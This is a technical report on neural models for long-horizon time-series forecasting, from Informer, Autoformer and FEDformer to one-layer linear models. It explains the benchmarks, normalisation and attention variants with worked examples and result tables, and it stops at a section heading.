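# Linear, MLP, transformer, convolutional and state-space models for long-horizon time-series forecasting

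## What is long-horizon forecasting, and how is it scored?

Long-horizon time-series forecasting is the prediction of hundreds of future values of one or more quantities from their past values. For example, a grid operator might want to forecast the hourly electricity use of 321 customers over the next thirty days, which is 720 values per customer. Most neural forecasters built before 2020 predicted 48 steps or fewer. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made longer forecasts a research problem of their own. It tested a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time, on the hourly temperature of an electrical transformer, and found that the network's error rose steeply beyond 48 steps. It proposed using a transformer instead, the neural architecture behind language models, and other groups soon built more forecasters of this kind. *Are Transformers Effective for Time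 Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then reported that one-layer linear models beat these transformers on nine standard datasets. Researchers have since debated how complex a model the task needs.

This report covers five families of forecasting model. A linear model computes each future value as a fixed weighted sum of past values. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) stacks several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to compute, from the input, how heavily to weight each token when updating the others. A convolutional model slides short filters of learned weights along the series and combines the local patterns they detect into longer ones. A state-space model processes the input in order, updating a fixed-size summary called the state, and computes the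 forecast from that state.

### The task, with a small example

The model receives a table X of L time steps by C variables and returns a table of the next T steps for the same C variables:

f : ℝ^(L×C) → ℝ^(T×C)

L is the length of the look-back window, and T is the length of the horizon. Many papers use "channel" or "variate" to mean variable. Some models also take covariates, which are extra inputs such as the hour of day or day of the week. In the electricity example with L = 96 and T = 720, the model takes 30,816 numbers as input and predicts 231,120.

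The table shows a toy case with L = 4, T = 2 and C = 2. It lists two customers' hourly use in kilowatt-hours and two naive forecasts that involve no learning.

| | Last four hours (input) | Next two hours (truth) | Repeat the last value | Repeat the last season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 10, 14, 12, 16 | 14, 18 | 16, 16 | 12, 16 |
| Customer B | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |

Here a "season" is a cycle of two hours; in real hourly data it would be a day or a week. Repeating the last value misses by 2, 2, 2 and 0. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses, (4 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, 1.5. Repeating the last season misses by 2, 2, 0 and 0, for an MSE of 2 and an MAE of 1. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 4 adds as much to the MSE as sixteen misses of 1, but only as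 much to the MAE as four misses of 1.

### Direct and iterated forecasting

An iterated (or recursive) forecaster learns to predict only the next step. To predict further ahead, it appends its prediction to the input window, drops the oldest value and runs again, so a horizon of 720 steps takes 720 runs. A direct forecaster predicts all T steps of the horizon in one pass and never takes its own predictions as input.

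Papers use the term "direct" slightly differently. *Stratify* (2024) defines the direct strategy as T separate models, one for each future step, and *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) has a further category, multiple-output, for one model with many outputs. Papers on long-horizon forecasting also call the single model "direct". The two approaches are equivalent for a one-layer linear model, because each future step has its own row of weights, but in a deeper network the T outputs of a single model share the inner layers.

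The trouble with iteration shows up in the simplest possible series, where each value is a multiple of the one before plus noise: x_t = φ·x_(t−1) + noise. Iterating h times multiplies the last observed value by φ a total of h times, so if the fitted coefficient is off by δ, the forecast is off by

[(φ + δ)^h − φ^h] · x_L

A small error in a one-step model can grow a great deal over a long horizon, though not always without limit. If φ is 1 and the fitted value is 1.005, the error is half a per cent of the last value after one step, 65 per cent after 100 steps, and about 35 times the last value after 720. The error diverges exponentially only if the fitted coefficient is larger than 1 in absolute value, so *The Granularity Paradox* goes too far when it concludes from the same set-up that even a minor bias makes a 365-step daily forecast diverge exponentially. With a true φ of 0.99 and a fitted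 value of 0.995, the error climbs to a quarter of the last value at around step 140, then falls to under 3 per cent by step 720, because the forecast and the true expectation both decay to the mean.

Direct forecasting has its own price, which is that it must estimate separate long-range relations from the same data. The textbook view holds that iterated forecasts have more bias and less variance, direct ones the reverse; Zeng and colleagues recommend iteration when T is small and the one-step model very accurate. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, question this. Take a linear rule on two past values, x̂_(t+1) = b₁x_t + b₂x_(t−1), and substitute it into itself:

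x̂_(t+2) = (b₁² + b₂)·x_t + b₁b₂·x_(t−1)

Iterating for two steps doesn't limit what the model can express, because every pair of two-step coefficients corresponds to some choice of b₁ and b₂. With only one past value, it does, because the two-step coefficient is b₁², which cannot be negative. Iteration can also increase the variance, since estimation errors in b₁ and b₂ pass through the square and product in the two-step coefficients. The derivatives of those two expressions determine whether the errors grow or shrink.

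Green and colleagues then trained very small MLPs on one of the standard datasets to predict two steps ahead, with 50 random seeds. The iterated version had lower error and higher variance, the opposite of the textbook view on both counts. In their synthetic series, iteration tended to win when the randomness was in the process, and direct forecasting when it was in the measurements. Because the experiment covered only two steps, it gives little reason to return to iteration at horizons as long as 720 steps. Zhou and colleagues built Informer to output the whole horizon at once, partly to stop errors accumulating and partly for speed, and the transformers that followed it do the same.

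### Normalising each window

Electricity use and road traffic drift upward over the years, so a model trained on early data is later tested on levels it wasn't trained on. The usual standardisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation of the training period, doesn't correct for this drift because both are out of date by the time of the test. Instance normalisation instead standardises each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, then reverses the transformation on the model's output.

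The lightest version subtracts the last value. Customer A's window of 10, 14, 12, 16 becomes −6, −2, −4, 0; if the model outputs −2 and 2, adding 16 back gives 14 and 18. Zeng and colleagues call a linear layer with this step NLinear. The version in widest use is RevIN, from Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, which removes the scale as well:

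x̃ = α·(x − μ)/σ + β

x̂ = σ·(f(x̃) − β)/α + μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the L values in the window, and α and β are learned in training. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero when all the values in the window are equal. For customer A, μ is 13 and σ is about 2.58. With α = 1 and β = 0, the model receives −1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and 1.16, and outputs of 0.39 and 1.94 convert back to 14 and 18.

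To test how much of this is necessary, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained the same transformer under several normalisations and tested it on dates and customers absent from the training data. The MSEs below are for L = T = 504. They are computed on unnormalised data, so they are not comparable with the benchmark scores further down.

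| Normalisation | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set mean and deviation | 23.04 | 6.99 |
| RevIN | 1.22 | 8.28 |
| RevIN without α and β | 1.23 | 8.29 |
| RevIN without α and β, training loss on normalised values | 0.87 | 8.26 |

The learned α and β contribute nothing. Computing the training loss before restoring the scale helps on electricity, probably because large customers then no longer dominate the loss. The huge gain in the electricity column comes partly from testing on new customers, whose consumption may be on a quite different scale. The usual benchmark tests on the same customers at later times, so the gain there should be smaller.

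Instance normalisation makes forecasts worse on the Traffic dataset. Berthelier and colleagues point out that the Traffic series differ little from one another or from year to year, so there was little drift to remove, and that a window's level and scale can help predict what follows. RevIN removes both. Once normalised, a window of 110, 114, 112, 116 is identical to customer A's, so the model has to forecast the same movement for both windows.

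### Splitting off the trend

Another common preparation divides the window into a slow part and a fast part:

trend_t = average of the k values centred on t

remainder_t = x_t − trend_t

Copies of the first and last values fill the gaps at the two ends. With k = 3, customer A's window has the trend 11.3, 12, 14, 14.7 and the remainder −1.3, 2, −2, 1.3. *Autoformer* (2021) describes an early transformer that repeats this operation in successive blocks of the network. DLinear, another of the linear models from Zeng and colleagues, splits the window once, applies a separate linear layer to each part and adds the results.

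Both use k = 25, and papers usually call the remainder "seasonal". The name fits hourly data, where 25 steps cover a day, so the average flattens the daily cycle and leaves it in the remainder. With readings every 15 minutes, 25 steps cover about six hours, and much of the daily cycle stays in the "trend". *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) lists as a weakness that the model cannot learn the averaging window from the data. FEDformer, a transformer that came after Autoformer, partly addresses this by mixing averages of several lengths.

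### Which series share weights, and which share information

With C series to forecast, a designer faces two separate choices. One is whether the past of one series may influence the forecast of another. The other is whether all series use the same weights. Writing x_c for the past of series c and θ for the weights:

| Type of model | Formula |
|---|---|
| Variable-independent, global parameters | x̂_c = f(x_c; θ) |
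| Variable-independent, local parameters | x̂_c = f(x_c; θ_c) |
| Variable-independent, hybrid | x̂_c = f(x_c; θ, η_c) |
| Cross-variable | X̂ = F(X; θ) |

The hybrid shares most weights across series and gives each series a few of its own, η_c. For a linear model on the electricity data with L = 96 and T = 720, the global version has 69,120 weights. Giving each customer a separate set raises the total to 22 million, and letting every past value of every customer influence every forecast raises it to 7.1 billion. The global version also has more examples to learn from. In the training loss that *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (Han, Ye and Zhan, 2023) gives for variable-independent models, each window counts as C examples for the one shared function, or 321 here. However, the global version can't use one customer's past use to forecast another's, even when the first foreshadows the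 second.

Papers often don't state whether a model's parameters are global or local. For *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) had to read source code to find out. They found, for example, that the MLP model TimeMixer has separate learned parameters for each series in its normalisation step. They also list the linear models of Zeng and colleagues as local, although the original paper describes shared weights and the released code has an option for either. The choice can change error enough to reorder a ranking of architectures. When Moretti and colleagues added local parameters to a plain transformer, its MSE at T = 96 fell from 0.151 to 0.136 on Electricity but rose from 0.392 to 0.417 on Traffic.

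### The datasets and the score

Most papers in the field use some or all of ten datasets.

| Dataset | Variables | Length (steps) | Interval | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 each | 17,420 | 1 hour | Oil temperature and load of electrical transformers in China |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 each | 69,680 | 15 minutes | The same transformers, read more often |
| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | Customers' electricity use |
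| Traffic | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | Meteorological readings from Germany |
| Exchange | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | Exchange rates of eight countries |
| ILI | 7 | 966 | 1 week | Influenza-like illness in the United States |
| Solar | 137 | 52,560 | 10 minutes | Output of photovoltaic plants |

The dataset tables in both Zeng and colleagues and Han and colleagues mistakenly give the ETTm interval as five minutes. Their descriptions give the correct interval of 15 minutes, which matches the data, since the ETTm series are exactly four times as long as the hourly ones. The "Weather" data in the Informer paper came from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, so its scores can't be compared with those on the German weather dataset.

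The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, which are 4, 8, 14 and 30 days in hourly data. In the Weather data, 720 steps cover five days, and in Exchange they cover nearly two years. The ILI dataset is too short for these horizons, so its horizons are 24, 36, 48 and 60 weeks. The look-back window is often 96 steps (36 for ILI), though researchers disagree about the best length.

Researchers split each dataset by date, typically with the first 70 per cent for training, the next 10 for tuning and the last 20 for testing; for the ETT sets the split is 12, 4 and 4 months. They then slide the window through the test period one step at a time, forecast from every position and average the errors over all N positions, T steps and C variables:

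MSE = (1/NTC) · Σ (z − ẑ)²

MAE = (1/NTC) · Σ |z − ẑ|

Each z is a standardised value, z = (x − m_c)/s_c, where m_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation of variable c over the training period. Scoring uses these values regardless of how the model normalises data internally. Standardising makes a large factory and a small flat count equally, and it gives the scores a rough scale. If the test period resembles the training period, always forecasting the training mean gives an MSE of about 1, and the squared difference between two unrelated values of a series averages about 2. An MSE of 0.14 corresponds to a typical error of 0.37 standard deviations. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) object in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* that a low average error does not guarantee that a forecast has the right trend or seasonal shape.

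Naive forecasts give the scale some further marks. Zeng and colleagues scored the repetition of the last value alongside their linear models and five transformers:

| MSE | Repeat the last value | DLinear | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, T = 96 | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| Weather, T = 96 | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Exchange, T = 96 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.148 |
| Exchange, T = 720 | 0.823 | 0.643 | 1.195 |

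On Electricity, the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, is worse than the training mean would be, because a forecast made at three in the morning extends the night's low demand through the following afternoons. Beating it on that dataset is therefore very weak evidence that a model forecasts well. On Exchange, which has no daily or weekly cycle, the naive forecast beat every transformer in the comparison at all four horizons, and a model that cannot match it has learned nothing useful about exchange rates. The comparison omits a seasonal repeat, which copies the last full cycle and would be a fairer test for Electricity and Traffic. A window of 96 hourly steps contains four daily cycles to copy, but copying a weekly cycle requires 168 steps.

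## How did early transformers make attention cheaper?

The first forecasting transformers treated each time step as a token and compared every token with every other, so doubling the look-back window quadrupled the computation. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried two ways to reduce this. LogTrans, Informer and Pyraformer use sparse attention, which compares each step with only a selection of the others. Autoformer and FEDformer identify periods or frequencies in the whole series instead of comparing single steps.

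### Self-attention over time steps

A transformer first converts each time step into a vector of numbers, its embedding. Three learned matrices turn the embedding of step i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, each a vector of d numbers. The output for step i is a weighted average of the values of all L steps:

y_i = Σ_j p_ij · v_j

p_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

Papers usually write this for all steps at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of three tables Q, K and V:

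Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The scaled dot product q_i·k_j/√d is the score of step j for step i, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The transformer then adds the attention output to the step's embedding, passes the sum through a small MLP and repeats this over several layers. Each layer runs several sets of matrices, called heads, in parallel.

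One attention head in one layer compares each of the L queries with each of the L keys, so it computes L² scores. That is 9,216 scores for a window of 96 steps and 518,400 for 720. Memory for these scores was the main obstacle for Li, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer*. They wanted to forecast electricity use from readings taken every 15 minutes, which add up to 672 steps in a single week.

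The formula also ignores order, because nothing in it refers to the positions of i and j. If one shuffles the time steps, each step gets exactly the output it had before. The model then can't distinguish a rising series from a falling one that contains the same values. The usual remedy is positional encoding, which adds to each embedding a vector that depends on the step's place in the window:

e_t = W·x_t + pos_t

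Li and colleagues learn the vectors pos_t in training. Many forecasting transformers also use covariates such as the hour and the weekday, so that two mornings can match even if their values differ. In *PRformer*, Yu, Yu and colleagues argue that reliance on positional encodings limits transformers, especially with long windows. They compute the embeddings with a recurrent network, which already processes the steps in order.

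### Comparing fewer pairs of steps

Li and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer with full attention on the occupancy of 963 San Francisco car lanes, then inspected its weights. Layer 2 had learned a pattern common to every day and layer 6 concentrated on weekends, while layer 10 put most of its weight on a few steps. If most weights are close to zero, computing all the scores is largely wasted effort. Their own model, which later papers call LogTrans, fixes in advance which scores to compute. Step l attends to itself and to the steps

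l − 1, l − 2, l − 4, l − 8, …

as far back as the window goes. With L = 96 that makes at most 8 comparisons per step, or 768 in total. Information from all the other steps arrives indirectly, through the layers. To cover a distance of 37 steps, write 37 as 32 + 4 + 1 and make one jump per layer, three in all. Every distance has a binary form like this, so ⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1 layers (7 for a 96-step window) connect each step to every earlier one. The memory needed for the whole stack grows as L(log L)².

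The mask assumes that the recent past matters in detail and that intermediate steps can relay the rest. Its spacing isn't matched to daily or weekly cycles. In hourly data, the same hour yesterday is two jumps away (16 + 8) and the same hour last week is three (128 + 32 + 8), and at each intermediate step the information mixes with whatever else that step has averaged in. *Extreme Adaptive Transformer for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes the related objection that a later fixed pattern, which combines neighbouring steps with steps at regular intervals, is the same whether a time step is normal or extreme.

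Li and colleagues compared masked attention with full attention twice, once with equal memory and once with equal window lengths, to measure the mask's effect on accuracy. The scores below are for one-day forecasts and give the total absolute error divided by the total absolute value of the true data, with the window length in brackets.

| | Full attention, same memory | Full attention, same window | Log-spaced mask |
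|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, every 15 minutes | 0.083 (293) | 0.082 (768) | 0.084 (768) |
| Traffic, every 20 minutes | 0.161 (254) | 0.147 (576) | 0.150 (576) |

With the same window, full attention was slightly better on both datasets. The mask helps only if memory is limited and a longer window improves the forecasts, which it does on Traffic but apparently not on Electricity. Another change in the same paper helped at least as much. It computes queries and keys from a short run of steps, so that attention matches shapes rather than single values. On Traffic, this lowered the error of full attention from 0.147 to 0.139 and that of the mask from 0.150 to 0.138.

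Informer chooses its comparisons from the data. As *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) describes the difference, LogTrans selects as a function of length and Informer by the magnitude of the attention. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a query whose weights are nearly equal just returns the average of all values, so there is little point in computing its scores. They measured how far each query's weights are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then simplified this to the largest score minus the mean score:

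M(q_i) = max_j s_ij − (1/L)·Σ_j s_ij, where s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d

A query with scores 4, 0, 0 and 0 gets M = 3, and one with scores 1, 1, 1 and 1 gets M = 0. Computing M exactly would take all L² scores and save nothing, so Informer estimates it from about L·ln L randomly sampled pairs. It then computes full attention only for the c·ln L queries with the highest M, with c = 5. Zhou and colleagues call this ProbSparse attention. For L = 720, it keeps about 33 queries and computes 5.5 per cent of the scores, counting the sampled ones. The saving is modest for L = 96, the window length that most benchmarks use, where it keeps about 23 queries and computes just under 30 per cent of the scores.

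The formula replaces the queries that are not selected with rows of zeros. All their scores are then 0, so the softmax gives every key a weight of 1/L, and each of these steps receives the plain average of all values. The transformer adds this attention output to the step's own embedding, so the step keeps its own information but receives nothing specific to any other step.

This loses information in at least two situations. A query may match many steps slightly better than the rest, such as all previous afternoons, but the average weights every step equally. A query may also have one very strong match that the random sample misses, which can easily happen when each query is compared with only about 5 of 96 keys.

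An attention matrix can also have few large weights even when every query is important. *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting* (2026) derives the best attention matrix for simple cases. If only the previous value of a series is predictive, each row has a single non-zero weight, just below the diagonal. All 96 queries then have a sharp peak, but Informer would keep only 23 of them and use an average for the other 73. When dependence on time and dependence on other series combine, the best matrix need not be sparse.

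To reduce computation and memory further, Informer shortens the series between layers, a step called distilling. A convolution of width 3 followed by max-pooling, which keeps the larger of neighbouring values, halves the number of steps each time, from 96 to 48 to 24. This assumes that neighbouring steps are largely redundant. In tests on the oil temperature in ETTh1, the version without distilling had the lower error in four of the six settings where both versions fitted in memory. But the version with distilling could read longer windows, and it had its lowest errors on those.

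The third change is the one-pass decoder, the part of the network that produces the forecast. The original transformer generates its output one step at a time. Informer's decoder receives recent known values followed by zeros as placeholders for the future, all with their time stamps, and fills in every placeholder at once. For a 168-hour forecast, the input might be the last 120 hours and 168 zeros. Zhou and colleagues compared this with step-by-step decoding in an otherwise identical model. At T = 336 the MSEs were close, at 0.207 for one pass and 0.201 for step by step, but at T = 480 they were 0.198 for one pass and 0.392 for step by step.

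A separate test, again on ETTh1 oil temperature, isolates ProbSparse attention from the other two changes:

| MSE | Look-back window | ProbSparse | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 336 | 336 | 0.249 | 0.241 |
| T = 336 | 720 | 0.225 | 0.214 |
| T = 336 | 1,440 | 0.216 | Out of memory |
| T = 720 | 720 | 0.271 | 0.259 |
| T = 720 | 1,440 | 0.261 | Out of memory |
| T = 720 | 2,880 | 0.257 | Out of memory |

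The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Full attention was more accurate wherever it fitted in memory. ProbSparse attention needed twice the window to come close to that accuracy at T = 336, and four times the window to slightly exceed it at T = 720. But in the paper's main comparison, which uses shorter windows and more datasets, Informer had the best score more often than the same model with full attention (32 times against 12 for single series, and 33 against 14 for multiple series).

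*Pyraformer* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) builds a pyramid of nodes on top of the time steps. A convolution initialises each higher node as a summary of C nodes in the layer below. Each node then attends to its C children, its parent, and a group of A nodes on its own level, made up of itself and its nearest neighbours (A is 3 or 5 in the paper's experiments). For a 96-hour window with C = 24 and A = 3, the pyramid has 96 hour nodes and 4 day nodes. An hour node attends to at most 4 nodes and a day node to at most 27, which makes 488 comparisons in all. Information can travel between the first and last hours in five hops, with one up to the day level, three between neighbouring days and one back down. Computation grows linearly with the window length L, and with a suitable choice of C, the maximum number of hops between two time steps doesn't grow with L.

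The pyramid works well if the distant past matters mainly through summaries, such as last Tuesday's general level. It loses the exact timing of a distant event, because an hour's details pass through a day node that also carries 23 other hours. But leaving out comparisons can also make forecasts more accurate. In one-step forecasts of wind power, Pyraformer, LogTrans and two other sparse designs all had lower errors than full attention. Liu and colleagues think this may be because the data contain many zeros and full attention overfits them.

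Liu and colleagues reported MSEs on ETTh1 that were 25 to 29 per cent below Informer's at horizons of 168, 336 and 720. However, their Informer scores are worse than those in the Informer paper (1.075 against 0.931 at a horizon of 168). Compared with the published scores, the reduction is 13 to 16 per cent.

A sparse attention pattern saves computation and memory only if the implementation skips the scores outside the pattern. Standard deep-learning libraries had no operation for Pyraformer's pattern, so a simple implementation would compute all L² scores and then discard most of them. Liu and colleagues wrote a custom GPU routine to avoid this. According to Zhou and colleagues, the public code for LogTrans did compute all the scores before discarding most of them, and it ran out of memory on the same long windows as full attention.

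### Working with periods and frequencies

The second approach relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of L values as a sum of waves:

X_k = Σ_t x_t · e^(−2πi·kt/L), with t and k running from 0 to L − 1

The frequency index k is the number of complete cycles a wave makes in the window. The size of the complex number X_k gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the wave's starting point. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes all L values of X_k in about L·log L operations, and an inverse transform recovers the original series.

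For example, 96 hourly values with a pure daily cycle, x_t = cos(2πt/24), cover four repetitions of the cycle, so the only nonzero Fourier coefficients are X_4 = 48 and its mirror image at index 92. For real-valued data, the upper half of the indices always mirrors the lower half. A weekly cycle would complete only 0.57 of a turn in this window, so it has no index of its own and spreads over several, most of them low.

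The same cycle shows up in the autocorrelation, which compares the series with a copy of itself shifted by τ steps:

R(τ) = (1/L)·Σ_t x_t·x_(t−τ)

| Lag τ in hours | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(τ) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a lag of 12 hours, the peaks line up with the troughs, and at 24 hours they line up with each other again. Squaring the magnitudes of the X_k and applying the inverse Fourier transform gives R for every lag at once, so the peak at lag 24 and the spike at index 4 both reflect the same 24-hour cycle (96/4 = 24).

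*Autoformer* uses this to replace the L² attention weights with a handful of lags. Its auto-correlation mechanism has four steps:

1. Compute queries, keys and values as before, and use the FFT to correlate the query series with the key series at every lag.
2. Keep the c·log L lags with the highest correlation, where c is between 1 and 3. For L = 96 that is between 4 and 13 lags.
3. Apply a softmax to those correlations to get one weight per lag.
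4. Shift the entire value series by each chosen lag and take the weighted average of the shifted copies.

In the example, the four best lags are 24, 48, 72 and 96, the last of which is equivalent to no shift. The shifted copies line up, so averaging them preserves the daily cycle. If the noise is independent across the four days, averaging also halves its standard deviation. On the Traffic data, the lags that the trained model selected clustered at 24 and 168 hours, matching the daily and weekly cycles expected in road use.

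Auto-correlation assumes that the series repeats with a stable period and that the same lags suit every step. Full attention could draw on values from last Saturday for a Saturday and from yesterday for a Tuesday, but auto-correlation applies one set of lags and weights to all steps, including those on public holidays. The shifts also wrap values from the start of the window around to the end, so a 24-hour shift aligns the most recent day with the oldest one. This does no harm to a pure cycle but would distort a series with a trend, which is one reason Autoformer's repeated removal of the trend matters.

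On the Exchange data, the lags Autoformer selected suggested monthly, quarterly and yearly cycles. These cycles are doubtful, since Autoformer, like the other early transformers, did worse on this dataset than a forecast that repeats the last value.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FEDformer*, move the computation into the frequency domain altogether. Where a transformer would apply self-attention, the Fourier version of FEDformer transforms the embedded series, keeps M randomly chosen frequencies (64 by default), multiplies each by its own learned matrix, sets all other frequencies to zero and transforms back. The random choice happens once, before training. Where the decoder consults the encoder, the part of the network that reads the past, FEDformer does use attention, but between frequencies:

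output = F⁻¹( pad( σ(Q̃·K̃ᵀ)·Ṽ ) )

Q̃, K̃ and Ṽ hold the selected frequencies of the queries, keys and values. The function σ is a softmax or a tanh, "pad" fills in the zeros, and F⁻¹ is the inverse transform. Attention compares M² = 4,096 pairs of frequencies, however long the series is.

The first of these two operations is a learned filter that strengthens, weakens or shifts each frequency by an amount that doesn't depend on the input window. It isn't attention in the usual sense, because it doesn't compare parts of the input with each other. When Zhou, Ma and colleagues replaced it with frequency attention, the MSE on ETTm1 rose at all four horizons, from 0.379 to 0.534 at T = 96, and barely changed on ETTm2. On that evidence, the fixed filter was at least as good as input-dependent weights.

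Zhou, Ma and colleagues choose frequencies at random because keeping only the lowest ones would smooth away abrupt changes that may matter, and keeping all of them would also keep the noise. They support this choice with a theorem about a table that holds the Fourier transforms of many series, one per row. If the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for nearly all of it, then with high probability a random subset of its columns is enough to reconstruct the rest with little error. They expect low rank because related series share cycles. In tests on the four ETT datasets, with between 2 and 256 frequencies, random selection gave lower errors than taking the lowest frequencies.

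The theorem is about what could be reconstructed from the chosen frequencies, but FEDformer's filter skips that reconstruction and sets the other frequencies to zero. This hardly matters in the encoder with a 96-step window, because a real series of that length has only 49 distinct frequencies and the filter selects up to 64 by default. The decoder works on a longer series, half the window plus the horizon, which at T = 720 is 768 steps with 385 distinct frequencies. A daily cycle in hourly data is at index 32, and a random choice of 64 frequencies includes it only about one time in six. If it is left out, information about the cycle has to pass through other routes, such as the connections that bypass the filter.

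Keeping only some frequencies also distorts isolated events. A single spike contributes equally to every frequency, so keeping a sixth of them returns a spike a sixth as high and spreads the rest over the whole window. FEDformer's second version therefore uses wavelets, which are short waves with a position in time as well as a scale. It splits the series into a coarse part and a detailed part, halves the length, and repeats this three times by default, using frequency blocks to process each part. In the published results, the wavelet version did better on Electricity, Traffic, Exchange and ILI, and the Fourier version did better on Weather and ETTm2.

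*A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) lists FEDformer's time complexity as linear in the series length L, as the original paper does, compared with L·log L for Autoformer. The linear figure assumes that only the M chosen frequencies are computed, which takes about M·L operations. With M = 64, this takes fewer operations than an FFT only if log₂ L exceeds roughly 64, and no time series is that long. In practice the FFT is faster, so FEDformer's advantage over Autoformer is only theoretical.

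### The gains reported between 2020 and 2022

All three of the best-known papers announced large improvements. The table gives their claims for forecasting several variables together.

| | Datasets and set-up | Compared with | Claimed reduction in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | Five datasets (three ETT sets, US weather, Electricity) | Two networks with recurrent layers | 27% at T = 168, 28% at 336, 34% at 720 |
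| Autoformer | Six datasets, L = 96 and T = 336 (36 and 60 for ILI) | The best of three transformers, two recurrent networks and a convolutional one | 38% on average |
| FEDformer | The same six datasets, L = 96 and T = 96 to 720 (36 and 24 to 60 for ILI) | Autoformer | 14.8% on average |

For single series, Zhou and colleagues also compared Informer with the recurrent model DeepAR and two statistical methods, ARIMA and Prophet, and claimed average error reductions of 49 to 65 per cent. FEDformer's claimed reduction for single series was 22.6 per cent relative to Autoformer.

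Autoformer's 38 per cent is an average of reductions that varied widely by dataset. The reduction was 74 per cent on ETTm2 and 61 per cent on Exchange, but 18 per cent on Electricity and 15 per cent on Traffic. FEDformer's figure depends on choosing the better of its two versions for each combination of dataset and horizon. The average reduction over the 24 combinations in its results is about 13 per cent with that choice, and about 8 per cent with the Fourier version alone.

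It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the new attention mechanisms. *Autoformer* includes an experiment that keeps the rest of the model, with its repeated trend-seasonal decomposition, and swaps only the mechanism. These are the MSEs on ETTm2 with L = 96:

| Mechanism inside Autoformer | T = 336 | T = 720 | T = 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-correlation | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.555 |
| Full attention | 0.375 | 0.537 | 0.667 |
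| LogTrans's mask | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.582 |
| ProbSparse attention | 0.481 | 0.822 | 0.715 |

Auto-correlation was the best of the four, but about 97 per cent of the improvement over a plain transformer came from the decomposition, at least on this dataset. At T = 336, adding the decomposition to the plain transformer reduced the error from 1.413 to 0.375, and then replacing full attention with auto-correlation reduced it to 0.339.

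The choice of baselines also matters. FEDformer's main results compare it only with other transformers. Zhou, Ma and colleagues left out classical methods and basic recurrent and convolutional networks because the Informer and Autoformer papers had found them weaker. In May 2022, *FreDo* reported that a baseline with no learned parameters, based only on the periodicity of the series, performed about as well as a leading transformer on various datasets. Later that year, one-layer linear models beat Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer.

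Researchers still use all three as baselines, as in *FourStat* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in time series. Most newer transformers instead apply attention to patches or whole series, a change that *Filter then Attend* (2025) traces to the observation that a single time step may carry little meaning. A window of 96 steps cut into non-overlapping patches of 16 has only 6 tokens, so full attention takes 36 comparisons.

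## How did a one-layer linear model beat them?

Zeng and colleagues pointed out that the early transformers forecast directly, while the older models they had outperformed were iterated forecasters. They suspected that most of the transformers' gains came from direct forecasting, which doesn't require a transformer. So they built the simplest direct forecaster they could, a single layer of weights, and compared it with five transformers on nine datasets.

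### Three linear models

Let x be the last L values of one series, and x_L the most recent of them. The three models are:

Linear: x̂ = W·x

NLinear: x̂ = W·(x − x_L) + x_L

DLinear: x̂ = W_t·x_trend + W_r·x_remainder

Each table of weights has T rows and L columns. All three models are variable-independent, with weights shared by all series.

One layer is enough to continue a cycle and a trend together. For the two customers in the toy example, whose last four hours were 10, 14, 12, 16 and 3, 1, 3, 1, this table of weights forecasts the next two hours exactly:

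W = [ −1 0 2 0 ; 0 −1 0 2 ]

For customer A it gives 2·12 − 10 = 14 and 2·16 − 14 = 18, and for customer B it gives 2·3 − 3 = 3 and 2·1 − 1 = 1. Each row takes the value from one cycle ago and adds its change from the cycle before that. Training on real data produces similar patterns. On Electricity, DLinear's large weights for a given future hour are 24 steps apart, at the same hour of each past day.

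Linear, DLinear and NLinear can represent nearly the same forecasts, but training gives them different weights. Their errors differ most on series whose level drifts. At T = 720, their respective MSEs were 0.698, 0.605 and 0.394 on ETTh2, and 0.964, 0.643 and 1.033 on Exchange. On Electricity they were almost equal, at 0.203, 0.203 and 0.210.

### The main result depends on the look-back window

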